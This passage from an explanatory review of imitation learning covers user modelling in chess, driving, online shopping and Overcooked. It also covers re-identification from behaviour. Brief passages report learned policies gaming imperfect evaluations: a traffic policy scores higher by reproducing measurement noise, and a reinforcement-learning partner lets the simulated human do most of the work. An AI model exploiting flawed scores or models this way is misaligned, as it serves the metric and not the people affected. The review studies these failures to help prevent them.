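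A model of the blindfolded player would wander into dead ends that the same player would avoid with a full view. A method that infers goals could make a worse mistake, because the recording shows the whole maze and the player's detours would look like a preference for dead ends. For a user model, the demonstrator should see what they normally see, and the recording should note what they saw.

### Recognising people by their moves

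A model that can adapt to someone from a few recordings may also be able to identify them. In Maia4All, the network that finds similar prototypes can also recognise individual players. When Tang and colleagues gave it about 20 games by one of the 1,100 prototypes, it identified the player correctly 89% of the time.

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a network that identifies chess players from their games. It converts each player's games into a list of 512 numbers and finds the closest match. Given 100 known games by each of 2,844 players and 100 games by an unknown one of them, it identified the right player 98% of the time. Accuracy was 86% when it used only the moves from the fifteenth onwards, which excludes most memorised openings. Both figures are for players whose games were not used to train the network. Among 41,184 players,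 it was right 54% of the time.

It did worse with top players, identifying the right one out of 2,157 in 31% of cases. Top players differ from the amateurs in its training data, which makes them harder both to predict and to recognise.

A small difference in prediction accuracy is enough to identify someone over many moves. The personal chess models from 2020 correctly predicted about 55% of their own player's moves and 50% of other players' moves. A hundred games contain about 4,000 moves, so the right model should score about 2,200 and a wrong one about 2,000. Chance typically shifts these totals by only about 32. With ten games, the expected scores are 220 and 200 and chance shifts them by about 10, so a few of the 399 wrong models are likely to outscore the right one. In the actual test, which left out the first few moves of each game, the right model scored highest 95% of the time with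 100 games and 47% of the time with ten. Accuracy was even higher when the models used only the players' blunders, at 98.9% with 100 games.

Removing names from a collection of personal embeddings would therefore do little to anonymize it. Anyone with some of a player's public games and access to the same network could compute a new embedding and look for the nearest one in the collection. According to the 2022 study, this could link a player's main account to one they want to keep private. Players can make recognition harder by varying their openings, but that means changing how they play.

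McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose chess partly because being recognised there usually does little harm, unlike being recognised from driving or from a mobile phone's movements. A system can reduce the risk of recognition by storing less about each person. For example, a chess site could keep only each player's skill level, which in Tang and colleagues' test would lower the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 51.5%.

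## How well do these models predict real people?

Researchers usually test imitation methods on demonstrations from trained programs, which are easy to collect, consistent and available in any quantity. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) checked whether conclusions from such tests also hold for demonstrations from people. They trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, with 11 demonstrations for each task. Two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering in a nail with a simulated robot hand, had one set of demonstrations from a program and another from people.

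Some of the best design choices depended on whether the demonstrations came from a program or from people. The best reward was log D − log(1 − D), which AIRL uses, for program demonstrations and −log(1 − D), which GAIL uses, for human ones. GAIL's reward remained the best for human demonstrations even after an absorbing situation removed its bias towards long episodes. Giving the discriminator actions as well as situations generally helped with program demonstrations but hurt with human ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger protection against overfitting.

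Orsini and colleagues suggest an explanation for the change in the best reward. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward minimises KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ\*), which is infinite if the policy ever does something the demonstrator never does. GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a fixed maximum. If the policy spends 10% of its steps on state-action pairs missing from the demonstrations, those pairs add only a twentieth of that maximum.

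An unlimited penalty does harm when the policy can't avoid the mismatch, as was the case here. People decided when they had finished, sometimes after more than 200 steps, whereas the policy's episodes always lasted 200. The policy therefore had to make similar movements at a different speed, which may also be why ignoring the actions helped. Two tasks are too few to establish that GAIL's reward is generally better for human data, but they do show that a ranking based on programs may not apply to people.

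### Pauses, memory and missing information

People pause to think. Suppose someone holding the hammer stays still for 19 steps and moves on the twentieth, while nothing else in the scene changes. A policy that depends only on the present situation has no record of how many steps have passed, so it learns to move with a probability of 5% at each step. It then has a 23% chance of moving within the first five steps and a 5% chance of still waiting after 60. If it always takes the most likely action, it never moves, because waiting is more likely at every step.

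People's aims can also differ from the score that researchers use to judge the policy. In the door task, the score is highest when the door is fully open, but a person may stop slightly earlier because the door looks open enough. Some of the hammering demonstrations scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect the person failed the task.

Other variation comes from information the person had but the log lacks, like the lorry the overtaking driver saw in the mirror. Adding the recent past to the policy's input can supply some of this information and would also let the policy time its pauses. But this input also gives the policy a shortcut that can make it much worse at acting on its own.

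### Causal confusion

The standard example of this problem comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The easiest rule to learn is to brake when the light is on, which treats an effect of braking as its cause. When the network controls the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never starts braking.

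This rule can score very well on recordings. Suppose a recording has 200 frames, the driver brakes once for 20 consecutive frames, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so its accuracy is 99%. A rule that brakes for pedestrians might start and stop braking a few frames too early or late and score 97%, but it would stop for a pedestrian. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the light follows braking there too.

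The recent past can act like the brake light, because it shows what the driver was just doing. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that only one received the car's recent path.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
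| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in the video game Pong by displaying the previous action as a small number on the screen. This lowered the policy's error on held-out recordings but also its score in the game.

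Their remedy is to train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, and then find out which inputs to keep. The modeller can do this by running versions of the network that use different inputs and comparing their rewards, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the versions disagree. The second approach took far fewer questions than DAgger. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both rewards and questions by varying the situation in which an episode starts, but applies this only to two simple control tasks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) specifically targets the copying of previous actions, and needs only recordings.

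Modelling users is harder still because a person's previous action sometimes does influence the next one. A driver may pass the second car on the left because they passed the first on that side. Removing the past from the model's input would then remove a real habit along with the shortcut. To tell the two apart, the modeller has to change the previous action, for example by asking the driver to pass the first car on the right and seeing which side they choose for the second.

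### Drivers on real highways

*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied GAIL to NGSIM, a public record of traffic on two Californian highways. The record covers 45 minutes on each highway and gives every vehicle's position ten times a second. In each test, a model drove one car while the others repeated their recorded movements, except that they braked if they were about to hit the model's car from behind. The team simulated each of 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times.

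Cloning predicted the car's movements best for about the first two seconds, after which its errors accumulated. GAIL was more accurate over longer periods. Only GAIL's policies and a hand-written controller stayed on the road for long. GAIL's policies also changed lanes about as often as real drivers, a closer match than any other model achieved.

GAIL's cars still differed from real ones. On straight roads, the best version kept steering slightly left and then right, and it rarely braked hard. The cars also followed the middle of the lane more closely than real drivers do, so their sideways error stayed at about half a metre. A habit such as driving slightly to one side of the lane could help identify a driver, but this model would miss it.

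Giving the network a memory improved GAIL but made little difference to cloning. Kuefler and colleagues also had to leave the car's previous action out of the input, because the policies relied on it too much. Causal confusion could explain both results. Copying the recent past nearly always works in recordings, but training in a simulator exposes a policy to the consequences when copying fails.

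The simulator caused some of the collisions, probably because the recorded cars couldn't react properly when the controlled car left its original path. Even the hand-written controller, which should never crash, crashed about as often as GAIL.

A simulator in which every car reacts needs a policy that can drive all of them. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* found that the errors of a policy trained on one car rose steeply as it controlled more of the traffic. PS-GAIL, the paper's multi-agent version, trains a single policy to control many cars at once, adding ten at a time until there are 100. Its errors rise much more slowly as it controls more cars. However, it assumes that all drivers have the same reward function, which the paper acknowledges is not true of real drivers.

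Another version, RAIL, subtracts R from the discriminator's reward for a collision or leaving the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². A smoother form phases in the braking penalty from 2 m/s², so braking at 2.5 m/s² subtracts R/4. Over 20 seconds, the cars trained with penalties stayed closest to the recorded ones in position and speed, and they crashed, left the road and braked hard less often than PS-GAIL's. The penalties reflect what most drivers try to avoid, so they are useful for simulating traffic in general. But in a model of one driver who often brakes hard, the braking penalty would suppress that habit.

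### Traffic benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's public benchmark, *Sim Agents*, compares more recent traffic models. A model receives one second of recorded traffic and a map, and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds for all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The benchmark measures how likely the real continuation was according to those 32 versions. For example, if eight of them give a car roughly its real speed at some moment, that speed gets a likelihood of about 0.25. The final score is a weighted average over ten features such as speed, with half the weight on collisions and leaving the road.

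In September 2025, Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, reported the highest score, 0.7858, for a model called SMART-R1. Its training has four stages:

1. Divide the recorded movements into a fixed set of short moves, and train a network to predict the next move, much as a language model predicts the next word. This is behaviour cloning.
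2. Let the network move the cars, but at each step choose whichever of its most likely moves stays closest to the recording. Train it on the moves that lead back to the recorded path.
3. Apply reinforcement learning with the benchmark's own score as the reward, and penalise the network for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.
4. Repeat stage 2, so that the network doesn't lose what it learned from the recordings.

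Stage 2 resembles DAgger, but uses the recording instead of querying a person. No stage uses a discriminator. Most of the score comes from cloning, since the original SMART model scored 0.7814 and a version with closed-loop fine-tuning (stage 2) scored 0.7846. A baseline in which everything continues at a constant speed scores 0.3985. The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

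The leading methods changed little in the first half of 2026. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for that year, but the leaderboards remain open. In March, *AutoWorld* (2026) listed SMART-R1 at 0.7858 and RLFTSim, which also uses reinforcement learning after imitation, at 0.7857. *RLFTSim* (2026) reports that scores from this extra training peaked within one pass through the data and then levelled off. In July, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) described the top of the leaderboard as mostly imitation models that predict moves in this way or train on their own rollouts. The paper's own model lets users adjust how a simulated driver behaves, which these models do not, but it scores 0.7145.

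A high score on this benchmark is little evidence that a model can predict what an individual driver will do. One second of driving shows almost nothing about a person's habits, so a model can only give the range of things that drivers in general might do next. A model can also score higher by reproducing errors in the data. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a recording in which measurement noise makes a car appear to hit the edge of the road. A policy that avoided the edge scored much lower than one that sometimes hit it.

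### Shoppers on Taobao

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator of customers for Taobao, one of the largest online shops, built to train a search engine without experimenting on real customers. The researchers first had the shop choose search results at random for some of its customers, which produced about 400 million records. Randomising the results reduces the risk of causal confusion. An ordinary search engine already shows people what they are likely to buy, so its logs make it hard to tell whether someone bought an item because of its position or because they wanted it anyway.

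One network generates customers and their searches, with extra terms in its objective to keep the mix of customer types realistic. A second network, trained adversarially like GAIL's policy, decides whether a customer buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. It learns alongside a model of the search engine, because customers will behave differently once the engine changes.

A million simulated customers closely resembled real ones in their mix of searches and spending power and in how often each type bought something. These comparisons test group averages, not whether the simulator predicts individual customers. The more demanding test was to train a search engine in the simulator and then use it in the real shop. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the pages it showed, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two engines trained directly on the records by supervised learning. Revenue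 rose by more than 2%.

The simulator's predictions became less useful over time. Shi and colleagues trained search engines in simulators built from one day's data and tested them in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Each engine's advantage over random results shrank. The engine trained on customers simulated by behaviour cloning lost its advantage faster, and after a month it did worse than random. The comparison didn't involve real customers, so it doesn't show how quickly the engines would lose their advantage in the actual shop.

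The simulated shop is also much simpler than the real one. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the engine recommends a list of 27 numbers instead of a specific item, and that its choices don't affect what the customer does in the next round. For example, a simulated customer can't become bored with similar products.

### Teammates in a virtual kitchen

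When a program works with a partner, a user model is useful if it helps the program cooperate. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. Programs usually learn games through self-play, practising with copies of themselves. An opponent's unexpected mistake helps the program in a competitive game, but a partner's unexpected mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players.

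The team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used behavioural cloning on half the games to build a model of a human player, then trained a partner with that model by reinforcement learning. A second model, cloned from the other half, stood in for a new person in simulated tests. The team chose cloning because it had worked better than GAIL in early trials. The cloned models sometimes got stuck, which can happen when a policy learns from pauses, so the team made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

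Sixty people then played with one of three partners, which had been trained with the clone, by ordinary self-play, or within a population of programs. The partner trained with the clone scored higher than both others in three of the five kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population).

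Partners trained by self-play had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would only go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited there while the person filled the other. The partner trained with the clone used both pots and adapted its route more often. It did less well in kitchens where the clone was a poor model of people, but the clone could be useful without being very accurate.

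Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the clone helped only because it behaves less predictably than a copy of the program. Later work showed, however, that variety among training partners can be enough. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a program to play with many self-play agents and with earlier, less skilled versions of each. This method, Fictitious Co-Play, used no human data. The program scored significantly higher with real people than a partner trained with a cloned human model, and people strongly preferred it.

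A varied population of training partners can still lack a particular person's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both tomatoes and onions, in which someone decides to cook only tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play partner added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. None of the agents it had trained with preferred tomatoes, presumably because the score didn't reward that preference.

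Later methods look for partners with different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such method with 25 people. It searches for agents that play well with copies of themselves but badly with each other. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only method whose partner did better than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a model of many artificial partners, then adjusting it with limited human data.

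A small amount of human data also helped in a recent driving experiment. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play for the equivalent of about 60 years, with a penalty for departing from the clone. In tests, the new policy caused collisions in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. The other road users only repeated recorded movements, so the test doesn't show how the policy would perform among drivers who respond to it.

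These studies are evidence against needing human data to build a good partner, but not against needing it to model a person. A program can work well with almost anyone without predicting what they will do. This is also true of the driving policy, which needed the clone mainly to choose the human convention where several would work equally well. But when someone's preferences can't be guessed from the score, like the preference for tomatoes, the partner has to learn about that person.

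### Simulated users built on language models

A language model can simulate a user without a log of that user's actions. The modeller describes the person and the situation, then asks what the person would do. The model can also write messages, unlike a policy that only turns pages or steers a car.

In tests, models predicted real people better when they had also learned from recorded behaviour. In Jha and colleagues' grid game, ROTE used each player's recorded moves to weight its programs, and it predicted people better than language models that guessed the actions directly. Training on human choices also made Centaur more accurate than the language model it started from. The leading traffic models use the training method of language models but learn only from movements, and one of them, SMART-R1, has just 7 million parameters.

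Simulated users that predict the next action well may still prefer a different shop design from real users. A developer who wants to use them to choose between designs can check for this by trying several designs on both groups. In Overcooked, the clone correctly predicted that partners trained with human data would do better, but it overestimated their advantage. A language model that plays a shopper needs the same check, because a believable explanation for buying something doesn't show that a real shopper would buy it.

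### Optimising a system against a user model

Even a fairly accurate user model can mislead a developer who uses it to find the best design. Suppose 100 designs for a shop would each lead 10% of real customers to buy something. A user model estimates the rate for each design, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest estimate will be about 12.5%. With 10,000 such designs and an equally accurate model, it will be about 13.9%, because searching more designs turns up larger errors.

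Reinforcement learning searches widely and can reach situations that the user model has no data about. Carroll and colleagues saw this with a program that planned its moves using a model of its partner. The program did well when it had an exact model of the simulated person, which was cloned from half of the human games. When it used a clone trained on the other half instead, it often got stuck in loops and could do much worse. In one of the game's kitchens, the partner trained by reinforcement learning let the human model do most of the hard work, which real people might be less willing to do.

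Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could do well in their simulated shop but badly in the real one. Their solution was to keep the search engine close to what the shop had tried before. The engine's action is a list of numbers, and most recorded actions were small, so they reduced the reward for large ones:

r′ = r / (1 + ρ max(‖a‖ − μ, 0)).

Here ‖a‖ is the size of the action, ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01. An action of size 0.51 therefore earns two thirds of the usual reward. In the real shop, the engine trained with this rule always sold more than the one trained without it. But keeping the engine close to past behaviour also limits how much it can improve on that behaviour. The penalties for departing from earlier behaviour in SMART-R1 and in Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play involve a similar compromise.

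People also change their behaviour in response to the system. In one Overcooked kitchen, the self-play partners always took the same route to deliver soup, even when a person was in the way, so people learned to keep that route clear. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why the self-play partners did better with people than in simulation, because the clone used in simulation never learns. Adapting can also work against a system. If self-driving cars always give way to drivers who push in, more drivers may start pushing in, and a model trained on older recordings would not predict this change.

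Carroll and colleagues suggest regularly collecting new games between people and the current partner and retraining the human model on them. This is DAgger applied to the user model, and it corrects the model's errors in situations that the system creates. The new games also record how people have adapted so far. But each new version of the system gives people something else to adapt to, so the developer has to test on real users after every round of training.
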